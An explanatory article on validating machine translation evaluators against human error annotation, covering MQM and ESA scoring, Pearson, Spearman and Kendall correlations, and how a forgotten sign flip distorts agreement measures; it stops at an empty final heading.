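# Validating automatic evaluators against human error annotation: correlation measures, score direction, and judging with or without a reference

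## Automatic evaluators and human error annotation

An automatic evaluator is a program that scores generated text in place of a human reader. Developers of translation systems, summarizers and chatbots rely on them because human judging is slow and expensive. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) point out in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* that new models appear every month, too fast for regular human studies. But an evaluator is only useful if its scores track quality. Researchers usually check this by comparing the scores with human judgments of the same texts, which they call meta-evaluation. The most detailed human judgments come from error annotation, where experts mark each mistake in a text. This method is most developed in machine translation.

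*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates evaluation with a mistranslation. The source (the input text) is the Italian *Non parliamo italiano* ("We don't speak Italian"), and the output is "I don't speak Spanish!"

An annotator who compares the two would certainly mark "Spanish", very likely "I", and perhaps the exclamation mark. Each marked error has a position and a severity. Under the rules of WMT (2026), the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, an error is major if it confuses the meaning or misrepresents the source, and minor if it leaves the core message intact. So "Spanish" is a major error that starts at character 14 (counting from zero) and ends just before character 21. The exclamation mark is minor at most. Annotators could reasonably disagree about "I".

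An evaluator returns at least one number. In the illustration it is 25 on a scale from 0 to 100. Some evaluators also mark errors. For example, the prompt in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) instructs a language model to find the error spans, choose a severity for each, and score the whole translation from 0 to 100. To compare an annotator's marks with an evaluator's number, researchers need a single human score per text, called the gold score. They get it by weighting the errors or by having the annotator give a number too.

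### How evaluators arrive at a score

The simplest evaluators count overlap with a reference, which is an example of a good translation, usually written by a person. BLEU measures what fraction of the output's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference, and it lowers the score of outputs that are too short. If the reference is "We don't speak Italian." and punctuation marks count as words, then two of the five words in "I don't speak Spanish!" match, and so does one of its four word pairs. A correct translation can also lose credit, because two of the six words in "We do not speak Italian." are not in the reference. chrF similarly compares runs of characters, so an output with the right word in the wrong form still gets partial credit.

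BERTScore and YiSi-1 compare words by similarity instead of requiring exact matches. A pre-trained language model turns each word of the output and the reference into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. Words that people use in similar ways get similar embeddings. BERTScore aligns the words of the two texts by how close their embeddings are, then computes how much of each text has a counterpart in the other. YiSi-1 does something similar but gives rare words more weight. Synonyms therefore mostly count as matches. But people also use "Spanish" and "Italian" in very similar ways, so these evaluators could easily penalize the worst error in the example too lightly.

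COMET and MetricX are regression models that learn to predict human scores from past examples. COMET-22 computes embeddings of the source, the output and the reference and derives a score from all three. Its developers trained it mainly on human ratings of translations at WMT from 2017 to 2019. Google's MetricX-25 adapts Gemma 3, an open-weight language model with 12 billion parameters, by replacing the part that writes text with one that produces a single number. Juraska and colleagues trained it first on ratings mostly from non-experts, then on a mixture of those ratings and scores derived from experts' error marks. They also added artificial bad translations, such as fluent text unrelated to the source, because ordinary WMT data contain too few such errors.

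One of their example inputs to such a model contains a Czech sentence, the British English reference "It was like having felt a draught from a grave", and an output that differs only in the spelling "draft". The input also names both languages and the type of human score to predict. BLEU would count "draft" as a miss, but a regression model can learn that human judges hardly care about the spelling difference.

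GEMBA and TASER prompt a general-purpose language model to judge the translation, without training it on human scores. The 2025 version of GEMBA uses GPT-4.1 mini, and TASER uses OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Lavie and colleagues also gave twelve general-purpose models, from Mistral 7B to Claude 4, the same fixed prompt with no worked examples. Several teams now fine-tune large language models on human scores, so the distinction between prompted models and regression models is not sharp.

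| Evaluator | Method | Source | Reference | Training on human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF | word or character overlap | no | required | no |
| BERTScore, YiSi-1 | embedding similarity | no | required | no |
| COMET-22 | regression | yes | required | yes |
| COMETKiwi-22 | regression | yes | no | yes |
| MetricX-25 | regression | yes | optional | yes |
| GEMBA-v2 | prompted language model | yes | no | no |
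| TASER | prompted language model | yes | optional | no |

A reference-based evaluator judges an output using a reference. A reference-free evaluator uses only the source and the output, an approach the translation literature also calls quality estimation. BLEU cannot run without a reference, whereas a reference-free evaluator can score a translation as soon as a user requests it. Whether a reference improves the judgments is disputed.

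### What WMT does

WMT grew out of annual workshops that began in 2006, and according to *Remedy* (2025) it has tested evaluators against human judgments since 2008. The organizers of its main translation task collect many systems' translations of the same source texts and have people judge them. Participants in the evaluation task receive the sources and translations, plus references for most language pairs, and submit a score for every translation. The organizers then determine whose scores agree best with the human judgments from the main task.

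The resulting data sets are big. The 2022 edition covered 392,647 segments, 40 systems and 16 language pairs. Expert error marks are scarcer: in 2024 the part with the most detailed annotation had 68,502 segments in three language pairs. (A segment is the unit that gets one score. It used to be a sentence and is now often a paragraph.)

WMT (2026) listed 21 language pairs and three tasks for 2026: marking errors, predicting a score, and deciding whether a segment is free of errors. Other researchers could contribute "challenge sets", collections of examples built to make evaluators fail. Annotators mark the error spans and then give a score from 0 to 100, with three systems' outputs on the screen together. WMT (2026) closed submissions on 2 August and expected the human judgments to be complete around September, so participants could not tune their evaluators to them. Professional translators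 wrote the 2025 references from scratch, while the 2026 references are machine translations that people corrected, or texts that an automatic procedure generated and selected.

### Segments and systems

Researchers check an automatic evaluator's agreement with human annotators at two levels. At the segment level, they compare the scores of individual outputs. At the system level, they combine each system's scores over the whole test set, usually by averaging, and then check whether the evaluator and the humans agree about which systems are better.

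An evaluator can score individual segments poorly and still rank systems well, because averaging reduces random error. If its score for each segment is the human score plus a random error of typically 20 points, it is too inaccurate to judge a single segment. Over 400 segments, however, the error of the average shrinks to about 20/√400, or one point, which is small enough to separate most systems.

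An evaluator whose errors are not random can agree well with humans on individual segments but still rank systems wrongly. For example, it might judge individual outputs well but add three points to everything from one particular system. Segment-level agreement would barely suffer, but that system would overtake any rival that is really two points better. Something similar happens when developers tune a translation system to score well on a particular evaluator. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that might have been tuned this way, COMET-22's system-level agreement with humans rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed (0.849 to 0.840).

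In the same 2025 results, GPT-4.1 shared first place at the system level but came in the 18th rank group at the segment level, where chrF, a character-counting formula from 2015, was in the second. Lavie and colleagues found this surprising and did not fully explain it, but they mention that the source texts were deliberately hard and that the segments were longer and fewer than before.

A year later the split had mostly gone. The Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, reprint official WMT results for eight language pairs:

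| Evaluator | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.510 | 0.884 |

The strongest prompted models now lead at both levels, but gemba-poly, a prompted evaluator that runs on an older open-weight model, trails chrF in both columns. WMT also switched its segment-level measure between the two years, which may explain some of the turnaround.

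A company choosing a translation provider needs system-level results, while anyone who wants to catch bad translations or pick the best of several candidates needs segment-level results. According to *Ties Matter* (2023), methodologists also have a reason to prefer segment-level results, because these distinguish better between evaluators.

### Three classical correlations

*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) lists three traditional measures of agreement between human and evaluator scores, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients. Each ranges from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). We write xᵢ for the human score of output i, yᵢ for the evaluator's score, x̄ and ȳ for the average human and evaluator scores, and n for the number of outputs.

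Pearson's r measures how close the points (xᵢ, yᵢ) lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

The numerator grows when both scores are above average or both are below it. The denominator cancels the units, so humans can score from 0 to 100 and the evaluator from 0 to 1 without affecting the correlation.

Spearman's ρ ignores the sizes of the scores and looks only at their order. Rank the outputs once by human score and once by evaluator score, and let dᵢ be the difference between the two ranks of output i. Then

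ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

which is the same as Pearson's r computed on the ranks.

Kendall's τ goes through all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of outputs. A pair is concordant if the evaluator and the humans prefer the same output, and discordant if they prefer different ones. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Kendall's τ is the easiest of the three to interpret, because the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.5 means the evaluator orders three out of four pairs correctly.

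If humans score four outputs 90, 80, 70 and 20, and an evaluator scores them 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the evaluator swaps the top two but otherwise matches the human ranking. Pearson's r is 0.97, Spearman's ρ is 0.80, and Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without the lowest-scoring output, r and ρ both fall to 0.50 and τ falls to 0.33, even though the evaluator's other scores are unchanged.

All three coefficients fall, and r falls furthest because most of its 0.97 came from a single, easily spotted output. Lavie and colleagues identify this sensitivity to outliers as a weakness of r, as well as its assumption that a ten-point gap means the same everywhere on the scale. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) also criticizes r's sensitivity to outliers and proposes a variant, Pairwise Difference Pearson, which correlates differences between scores. WMT used this variant for its 2026 segment-level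 results.

Rank measures have the opposite defect. Swapping a 90 with an 80 lowers τ as much as swapping a 90 with a 20, although only the second mistake would worry a user. The formulas for ρ and τ above also assume that no two outputs have the same score. Error annotation routinely breaks that assumption, since every output without a marked error gets the same perfect score.

### The steps of a validation

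In practice a validation runs roughly in this order:

1. Collect outputs from several systems for the same sources.
2. Have experts mark the errors in every output, and turn the marks into one gold score per segment.
3. Run the evaluator on the same outputs without access to the human scores, and record whether it had a reference.
4. Put both sets of scores in the same direction, so that higher means better in each.
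5. Measure agreement on segments, with a rule for equal scores.
6. Measure agreement on the ranking of systems.
7. If the evaluator also marks errors, compare its marks with those of the experts.
8. Repeat the run with the reference added or removed, keeping everything else fixed.
9. Look for ways in which the evaluator could have reached its result without judging quality, for instance by giving low scores to every output whose source is hard to translate.

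## Turning marked errors into a gold score

Researchers mostly use one of two protocols to turn an annotator's marks into a gold score. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a formula computes the score from the marks. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), the annotator marks the errors and then chooses the score.

### Adding up errors with MQM

MQM started as a general catalogue of translation errors developed in two EU projects. WMT adopted the version from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). An annotator, usually a professional translator, sees a whole source document with one system's translation and works through it segment by segment. The context matters because a pronoun or a technical term can be fine in its own sentence but wrong in the document.

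For each error, the annotator highlights the words and chooses a category and a severity. The main categories are accuracy (such as mistranslations and omissions), fluency (grammar, spelling, punctuation), terminology, style, and locale (such as the format of names and currencies). Another category, non-translation, is for a whole segment too garbled for anyone to identify individual errors. Major errors here include actual mistakes in grammar as well as in translation. A third severity, neutral, records a purely personal opinion. Many MQM schemes also have a "critical" level, but Freitag and colleagues dropped it because they expected annotators to disagree about where it begins.

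Each mark then adds to the segment's penalty:

| Mark | Weight |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

If one annotator of the earlier output "I don't speak Spanish!" marks "Spanish" and "I" as major errors and the exclamation mark as a minor punctuation error, the penalty is 5 + 5 + 0.1 = 10.1. If a second annotator marks only "Spanish" as a major error, the penalty is 5. Freitag and colleagues average the annotators' penalties, which gives 7.55.

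The following invented data set has three systems, A, B and C, that translated the same four segments. The numbers are penalties:

| Segment | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Mean | 1.75 | 3.0 | 5.75 |

Here a penalty of 5 means one major error, and the penalty of 2 means two minor ones. On segment 4, A and B each have one major and one minor error (5 + 1 = 6), while C has two major errors and one minor (2 × 5 + 1 = 11). A has the lowest mean penalty, so it is the best system. A gold score should rise with quality, so researchers have to flip the sign of the penalties.

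Each segment allows three comparisons (A with B, A with C, B with C), which makes twelve in all. Three of them are ties: A and B on segment 1, B and C on segment 2, and A and B on segment 4. The first tie means the annotator found nothing wrong with either output. The other two are less informative, because one major error can be much worse than another and still carry the same 5-point penalty.

### Expert marks against crowd ratings

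Before 2021, WMT's gold scores mostly came from people who gave each translation a single rating without marking errors. Crowd workers rated translations into English by comparing them with a reference, while researchers and translators rated translations out of English by comparing them with the source.

Freitag and colleagues had professionals re-annotate outputs from the 2020 edition using MQM. They covered 1,418 English–German and 2,000 Chinese–English segments, with ten "systems" per language pair, some of them human translators. Each language pair had six annotators, with three assigned to each segment. To separate the effect of expertise from the effect of marking errors, they also collected plain 0–6 ratings from crowd workers and a different group of professionals.

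The new scores changed the rankings a lot. For English–German, the three human translations had mean penalties of 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41, and the best machine translation had 2.02. WMT's own ratings had ranked one of those human translations, a deliberately free paraphrase, last of ten. For Chinese–English, WMT had ranked a human translation last of nine, while MQM ranked it second of ten, and the two rankings were negatively correlated.

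The professionals' plain ratings ranked the systems much as MQM did, so expertise probably explains most of the reordering, at least at the system level. On individual segments, the plain ratings and the MQM scores agreed only moderately, with a Kendall's τ of about 0.5.

The ranking of automatic evaluators also changed completely. Their average system-level τ was higher against MQM than against WMT's ratings, rising from 0.44 to 0.64 for English–German and from 0.31 to 0.44 for Chinese–English. Almost all of them agreed with the experts better than WMT's human ratings did. Evaluators that had looked mediocre had scored low partly because the gold score was bad. But when the human translations were among the outputs, the average τ against MQM fell to 0.12 for English–German and 0.16 for Chinese–English. The experts clearly preferred the human translations, and the evaluators' scores mostly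 didn't reflect that preference.

### Weights, caps and length

Freitag and colleagues gave a major error a weight of 5, although the MQM standard recommended 10. They tried weights from 1 to 10 and resampled the data to see how stable the ranking of systems was under each. They chose 5 as the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart.

The choice of weights has little effect on system rankings. In the invented data, systems A, B and C have mean penalties of 3.0, 5.5 and 10.75 with a major weight of 10, and 0.75, 1.0 and 1.75 with a major weight of 1. A comes first and C last every time. In the 2020 data, counting only major errors produced almost the same ranking as the full score. The weights matter more for single segments, where one output may have a major error and another several minor ones.

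Punctuation accounted for 20% of all marked errors in the English–German data but, because of its low weight, less than 2% of the penalty points given to machine translations. Freitag and colleagues argue that minor punctuation errors rarely affect meaning and that software can easily fix them. A punctuation error that does change the meaning, like the missing comma in "Let's eat grandma", is major and receives the full 5 points.

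They also limited annotators to the five most severe errors in each segment. Together with the weight of 25 for non-translation, this keeps penalties between 0 and 25, so one terrible segment cannot dominate a system's average. But the cap also limits the total penalty for minor errors to 5 points, so an output with only minor errors, however many, can never score worse than one with a single major error.

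Length is a harder problem. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Error Span Annotation*, which introduced ESA, that a segment with two major errors has a penalty of 10, but if the same text and translation appear twice in a row, the penalty doubles to 20 although the quality is the same. This mattered less when segments were single sentences, but with paragraphs the penalty depends partly on how long the text is. Dividing by the number of words would remove that effect, but a disastrous mistake in a long paragraph would then hardly count.

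### Letting the annotator choose the score

ESA uses the annotator's own score instead of a formula. The annotator first marks each error as major or minor, with no category, and uses a special tag for missing text. They then score the whole segment from 0 to 100 with all the marks in view. Kocmi and colleagues call this priming, because marking the errors first should lead to a more considered score than only reading the text.

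One example is the sentence "I've entered the burrata dimension". The German translation used a verb for entering data, which also required a different auxiliary verb. The annotator marked both verbs, so a formula would penalize one mistake twice. The annotator's own score was 70.

To test the protocol, Kocmi and colleagues took outputs of twelve systems and one human translator from WMT's 2023 English–German data, for which expert MQM annotation already existed. Two new groups annotated them with ESA and a third with MQM. Both protocols ordered 94.9% of the 78 pairs of systems in the same way as the existing annotation. At the segment level, agreement with the existing annotation was low for everyone:

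| New annotation | Kendall's τ with the existing MQM scores |
|---|---|
| ESA, first group, annotators' scores | 0.227 |
| ESA, first group, penalties from the marks | 0.170 |
| ESA, second group, annotators' scores | 0.250 |
| ESA, second group, penalties from the marks | 0.236 |
| MQM, new group | 0.189 |

In both ESA groups, the annotators' own scores did better than penalties computed from the errors they marked. Annotators apparently know something about a segment that a count of errors leaves out. ESA was also cheaper, because the typical annotator needed 34 seconds per segment instead of 49, and the MQM specialists earned twice the hourly wage.

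ESA also produces fewer tied scores. In the existing MQM data, 30.8% of outputs had no marked errors and so received the same perfect score, whereas an ESA annotator can give two translations with no marked errors different scores, such as 90 and 100.

With MQM, unlike ESA, developers learn what kinds of errors a system makes, and anyone who dislikes the weights can change them and recompute the scores. ESA marks may also be less complete. When Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of a translation with random words, MQM annotators marked the damage in 76% of cases and ESA annotators in 56%. An ESA annotator can lower the score instead of marking the error, which is fine for a gold score but worse for checking whether an evaluator finds the right errors.

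### How much annotators disagree

The new MQM group in that experiment marked 0.53 errors per segment. The experts who produced the existing annotation had marked 3.37 per segment in the same translations, and their mean penalty was about six times as high. Kocmi and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to differences between the two groups of annotators. Their two ESA groups also differed. The second marked more than twice as many errors as the first but gave higher scores on average (84.5 against 81.8).

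Absolute scores from different annotation campaigns are hardly comparable, and sometimes even the rankings differ. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares WMT's ESA annotation with a new ESA annotation and with its own protocol. When ranked by error penalty, a human translation came first in WMT's annotation with 0.99, Claude 3.5 came first in the new ESA annotation with 7.56, and a system from the company Dubformer came first under the paper's own protocol with 8.21.

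Annotators in the same campaign also differ in strictness. In the 2021 study, mean penalties ranged from 1.69 to 2.45 among the six English–German annotators and from 3.50 to 6.27 among the six Chinese–English annotators, although everyone had a similar mix of work. If the strictest annotator had judged only one system's translations, that system would have looked much worse than it was. Freitag and colleagues avoided this by having each annotator judge all ten systems' versions of a document.

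Annotators do not agree very well with themselves either. Kocmi and colleagues asked their MQM annotators to repeat the task two months later. Only 29% of the errors overlapped with one the same annotator had marked in the other round, and only 12% also had the same severity and category.

One annotator per segment can be enough for ranking systems, which leaves more of the budget for additional segments. Freitag and colleagues simulated smaller campaigns with one annotator per segment and found that reproducing the full ranking with an expected τ of at least 0.9 took 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. Spreading the ratings over many documents, with three consecutive sentences from each, and rating the same sentences for every system both helped. A second annotator is more useful for segment-level validation, because errors in a single segment's gold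 score don't average out.

In 2025, WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 language pairs, with two separate judgments of every translation, and MQM for the other two, according to Lavie and colleagues. The second judgment shows how hard a language pair is to annotate. It also provides a human benchmark, because researchers can treat one annotator as if that person were an automatic evaluator. Some automatic evaluators, however, match the gold score better than a second annotator does.

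Researchers also need to catch careless annotators. Kocmi and colleagues did this with their damaged translations, such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." The undamaged version got the better score in 86% of cases under ESA and 78% under MQM. In 2025, WMT instead had all annotators judge the same fixed set of translations, which Lavie and colleagues say works better than improvised attention checks. Nonsense words mainly catch annotators who aren't reading, but a shared set can also show who is unusually strict.

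### Reviewing the marks

Another way to improve the gold score is to have someone check the marks. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional annotators documents that already contained MQM marks and let them delete, change or add marks. The existing marks came from the annotator's own first pass, a colleague or an automatic system, and the annotators did not know which.

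| Source of the first marks | Kept unchanged | New errors added, relative to the first marks |
|---|---|---|
| Same annotator | 81–83% | 30–41% |
| Another annotator | 62–67% | 55–59% |
| Automatic system | 48% | 174–202% |

The ranges cover Chinese–English and English–German. Even annotators who reviewed their own work added far more error marks than they deleted, so the main problem with a single pass seems to be that annotators miss errors.

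Reviewers might also trust the existing marks too much. To test this, Riley and colleagues planted false major errors on words that no annotator had marked. Reviewers deleted 82% of them in Chinese–English and left 13% untouched. In English–German, they deleted 71% and left 25% untouched. A few reviewers accounted for much of what was left untouched, including one who kept 79% of the false errors they saw.

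Overall, the review improved agreement between annotators. Riley and colleagues measured how often two annotations agree on which of two outputs is better, or that the outputs are equal. For English–German, agreement between separate annotators rose from 0.572 to as much as 0.659 when both annotations had been reviewed. For Chinese–English, it rose less, from 0.526 to 0.566.

Starting from automatic marks also improved the annotations and took slightly less time. But the practice looks risky for validating evaluators, because if annotators keep about half of an automatic system's marks, the gold score may favor evaluators that resemble that system.

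### Several translations at once

Ordinary MQM shows one translation at a time, so an annotator can mark an error in one system's output and overlook the same error in another's. The two outputs then get different gold scores for no good reason. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, measured how consistently annotators mark errors that two translations share. Showing the two translations side by side raised consistency from 27% to 68% for Chinese–English and from 45% to 79% for English–German. Consistency also improved for pairs of systems that had not appeared together, though by less.

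Agreement between annotators also rose. Song and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. α rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese–English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English–German. These values are still low, but the researchers had deliberately paired systems of similar quality.

WMT's 2026 protocol, contrastive ESA or cESA, applies the same idea to ESA by showing several translations of a document next to each other. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, describe it in detail. The annotator can return to earlier screens and revise. Text in the wrong language automatically means a major error and a score of 0. Scores move in steps of 5, and each range has a description:

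| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 85–100 | very good, needs little or no proofreading |
| 65–80 | good, needs light proofreading |
| 45–60 | acceptable, usable only after substantial revision |
| 25–40 | borderline, needs a major rewrite |
| 0–20 | not acceptable, needs a new translation |

With only 21 possible scores, ties are likely to be more common than on the old continuous scale.

Zouhar and colleagues first tested the new scale and guidelines by showing annotators one translation at a time. The average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, but annotation took about 11% longer. They write that the ranking of systems also became more stable, but their figures show no gain (0.964 before, 0.962 after).

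In a larger test, professional translators judged nine systems and one human translation from English into Japanese, with one to four translations on the screen at a time. Showing three worked best. Compared with showing one, it reduced the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average difference between annotators from 20 points to 17.

Annotators marked fewer errors with three translations on the screen (1.5 per segment instead of 1.9), although one argument for the method is that seeing an error in one translation helps annotators notice the same error in the next. All ten average scores rose, by between 1.6 and 6.5 points, and the human translation moved from fifth place to third. Showing a stronger translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average. That is less than the gap between most systems, and random grouping spreads the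 effect across them.

### Choosing what to annotate

Expert time is expensive, so organizers do not annotate everything. In 2025 WMT used chrF to measure how much the systems' translations of each source differed, and annotated only the half of the sources where they differed most. For each chosen source, people judged the translations from all the selected systems. This avoids spending money on near-identical translations that do little to show which system is better. But the gold scores no longer represent ordinary text, so an evaluator's agreement with them may not carry over to ordinary translations.

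WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every submitted system except obviously broken ones, but to sample the weaker systems less and less as annotation went on. The average scores of weak systems will therefore be noisier than those of strong ones. WMT also removed English–Korean from the evaluation task because it could not obtain human evaluations for it.

The organizers also widened the definition of an error. Each text came with instructions, such as to use a formal tone or the terms in a glossary, and a translation that ignored them contained an error even if it was otherwise perfect. Annotators judged translations of speech against the original video, and translations of social media posts with a screenshot in view. WMT gave evaluator developers access to these materials but did not require their use. An evaluator that is given only the source text and the translation can therefore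 miss errors that are obvious to the annotator.

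## Putting human and automatic scores in the same direction

Penalties rise as a translation gets worse, while most automatic evaluators' scores rise as it gets better. Correlating the two directly therefore gives a negative correlation for a good evaluator. Score negation fixes this by multiplying the penalties by −1, so an output with one major error scores −5 and one with no errors scores 0. The step is simple, but it is easy to forget, to do twice, or to apply to scores that don't need it, and the mistake doesn't show up in some measures of agreement.

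### Which way the scores run

| Score | Usual range | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| MQM penalty | 0 to 25, or uncapped | 0 |
| Negated MQM penalty | −25 to 0, or uncapped | 0 |
| ESA score | 0 to 100 | 100 |
| BLEU, chrF | 0 to 100 | 100 |
| COMET-22 | roughly 0 to 1 | 1 |
| MetricX-25, before conversion | 0 upwards | 0 |

A score of 0 is perfect on both MQM scales and for MetricX-25's unconverted output, but terrible for ESA, BLEU, chrF and COMET-22. WMT's older ratings often come as z-scores, where 0 means average because each rater's scores are shifted and rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

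Scores from evaluators with the same name can run in opposite directions. In *MetricX-23*, Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) negated the MQM penalties for both training and evaluation, so their scores ran from −25 to 0, with higher being better. But the MetricX-23 models that Google released publicly predict the penalty itself, from 0 to 25, with lower being better.

MetricX-25 is trained on two kinds of human scores, 0–100 ratings and penalties. Juraska and colleagues converted the ratings to run in the same direction as the penalties. Before submitting to WMT, they converted the model's outputs to a 0–100 scale for language pairs with ESA annotation and to negative numbers for those with MQM.

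The range of gold scores can also vary by language pair. According to *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025), WMT's 2022 gold scores ran from −25 to 0 for English–German and Chinese–English but went up to 100 for English–Russian. All three rise with quality, so a script that negates everything labelled "MQM" would reverse their direction. Pooling the three language pairs into one Pearson correlation would also be a mistake, because an evaluator could get a high correlation just by giving English–Russian outputs higher scores than the rest.

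Lavie and colleagues calculated their results with mt-metrics-eval, an open-source toolkit from Google. Its converter for MQM annotation adds up each annotator's penalties for a segment, averages over the annotators, and then runs these two lines:

```
if not FLAGS.unbabel or FLAGS.recompute_unbabel:
    global_score *= -1
```

The second line negates the penalty. The condition skips files in the format of the translation company Unbabel, which already contain a finished score. If the user asks the converter to recompute that score from the individual errors, the result is a penalty, so the converter negates it too.

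After conversion, the human scores run in the same direction but on different scales. For example, the toolkit's 2020 English–German data contain three human scores for a system from the company OPPO: −2.25 from MQM, 3.79 from professionals' plain ratings, and 5.02 from crowd workers' ratings. The different scales don't matter for the measures used here, as long as no single calculation mixes them. Replacing a penalty x with −x, 25 − x or 100 − 4x also gives the same correlations, because all three are linear functions of x with a negative slope.

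### What a forgotten minus sign does

Suppose an evaluator scores the twelve outputs of the invented data set, and that it also predicts penalties:

| Segment | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Mean | 2.375 | 2.75 | 4.6 |

This is a good evaluator. It ranks the systems in the order A, B, C, as the experts did. Of the twelve pairs of outputs within segments, the experts scored three as ties and preferred one output in the other nine. The evaluator matches their preference in eight of those nine. The exception is in segment 3, where it ranks C above B.

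Now suppose a researcher negates the experts' penalties but forgets to negate the evaluator's:

| Measure | Both negated | Evaluator not negated |
|---|---|---|
| System-level Pearson's r | 0.988 | −0.988 |
| System-level Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ | 1 | −1 |
| Squared system-level r | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Plain pairwise accuracy within segments | 8/12 | 1/12 |
| Tie-calibrated accuracy | 10/12 | 3/12 |

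Negating one set of scores flips the sign of every product in the numerator of Pearson's r. The denominator uses only squared deviations, so it stays the same, and r becomes −r. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so it changes sign too. Kendall's τ also changes sign, because its numerator is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, and negation swaps the two. If both sets need negating and the researcher negates neither, all three coefficients are still correct, because the two sign changes would have cancelled.

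**Plain pairwise accuracy** is the share of all pairs that the evaluator orders as the humans did. If the evaluator never ties, it gets every untied pair either right or wrong, and a wrong sign swaps the two groups. The accuracy with the wrong sign is therefore the share of untied pairs minus the original accuracy, here 9/12 − 8/12 = 1/12. The better the evaluator, the closer this gets to zero, so the mistake is easy to spot.

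**Tie-calibrated accuracy** also gives credit for ties, and it chooses a threshold below which a difference in the evaluator's scores counts as a tie. With a large enough threshold, the evaluator ties every pair and gets credit for the pairs that humans tied, so the result can't fall below the share of human ties. In the example, this floor is 3/12. In a data set where humans tied half of the pairs, an evaluator with the wrong sign would get at least 0.5, which makes the bug look like a weak evaluator. If the chosen threshold ties nearly all pairs, the sign may be wrong.

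**Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA)** compares how strongly the human scores and the evaluator's scores support one system over another, for each pair of systems. The credit for a pair is 1 − |pₕ − pₑ|, where pₕ is the p-value from the human scores and pₑ is the p-value from the evaluator's. Each is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if it is clearly worse, and around 0.5 if there is no clear difference. If the evaluator's scores have the wrong sign, pₑ becomes roughly 1 − pₑ. With pₕ = 0.03 and pₑ = 0.10, the credit drops from 0.93 to 0.13. But if both values are 0.5, the credit is 1 with either sign. A reversed evaluator can therefore still have a fairly high SPA on a test set with many nearly equal systems.

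**Squared correlations** don't change when a score's direction is reversed, so reporting only r² hides the reversal. This is sometimes harmless. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) concerns a different use of evaluators, in which their scores are combined with a small set of human judgments so that fewer judgments are needed. In the standard theory behind such methods, the saving depends on the squared correlation, because the method estimates the evaluator's weight from the data and that weight can be negative. A reversed evaluator could therefore be useful for this purpose and still rank the worst system first on a leaderboard.

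Averaging over language pairs makes the mistake even harder to notice. WMT's overall result for 2025 gave equal weight to each of the 14 language pairs with ESA annotation and the two with MQM (Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean). Suppose an evaluator's outputs are good 0–100 scores for the ESA pairs but positive penalties for the MQM pairs. If its correlation would be 0.8 on every pair with the right sign, the average falls to 0.6. If its tie-calibrated accuracy is 0.55 with the right sign and 0.30 with the wrong one, the average falls only from 0.55 to 0.52, which is too small a drop for anyone to investigate.

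### Absolute values

Some evaluators are supposed to correlate negatively with quality. TER, for example, counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference. WMT's 2019 report printed the absolute values of the system-level correlations so that TER could be listed next to BLEU.

This only works if every evaluator really has the direction its developers intended. REUSE, a reference-free evaluator from 2022, had a system-level correlation of −0.51 with the English–German MQM scores and ordered only 33% of the system pairs correctly. Without the minus sign it would look mediocre. With it, REUSE is clearly worse than a coin toss at choosing the better system. (The number alone can't tell whether REUSE judged badly or its scores had the wrong sign.)

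Absolute values also make noise look like agreement. In 2020, a sentence-level version of BLEU had a segment-level correlation of −0.046 for Polish–English, which is close to zero. Averaging absolute values over many language pairs would count this and every other small negative correlation as slightly positive.

It is better to establish each evaluator's direction from its documentation, negate the ones that predict penalties, and report the correlations with their signs.

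### Inversions and clipping

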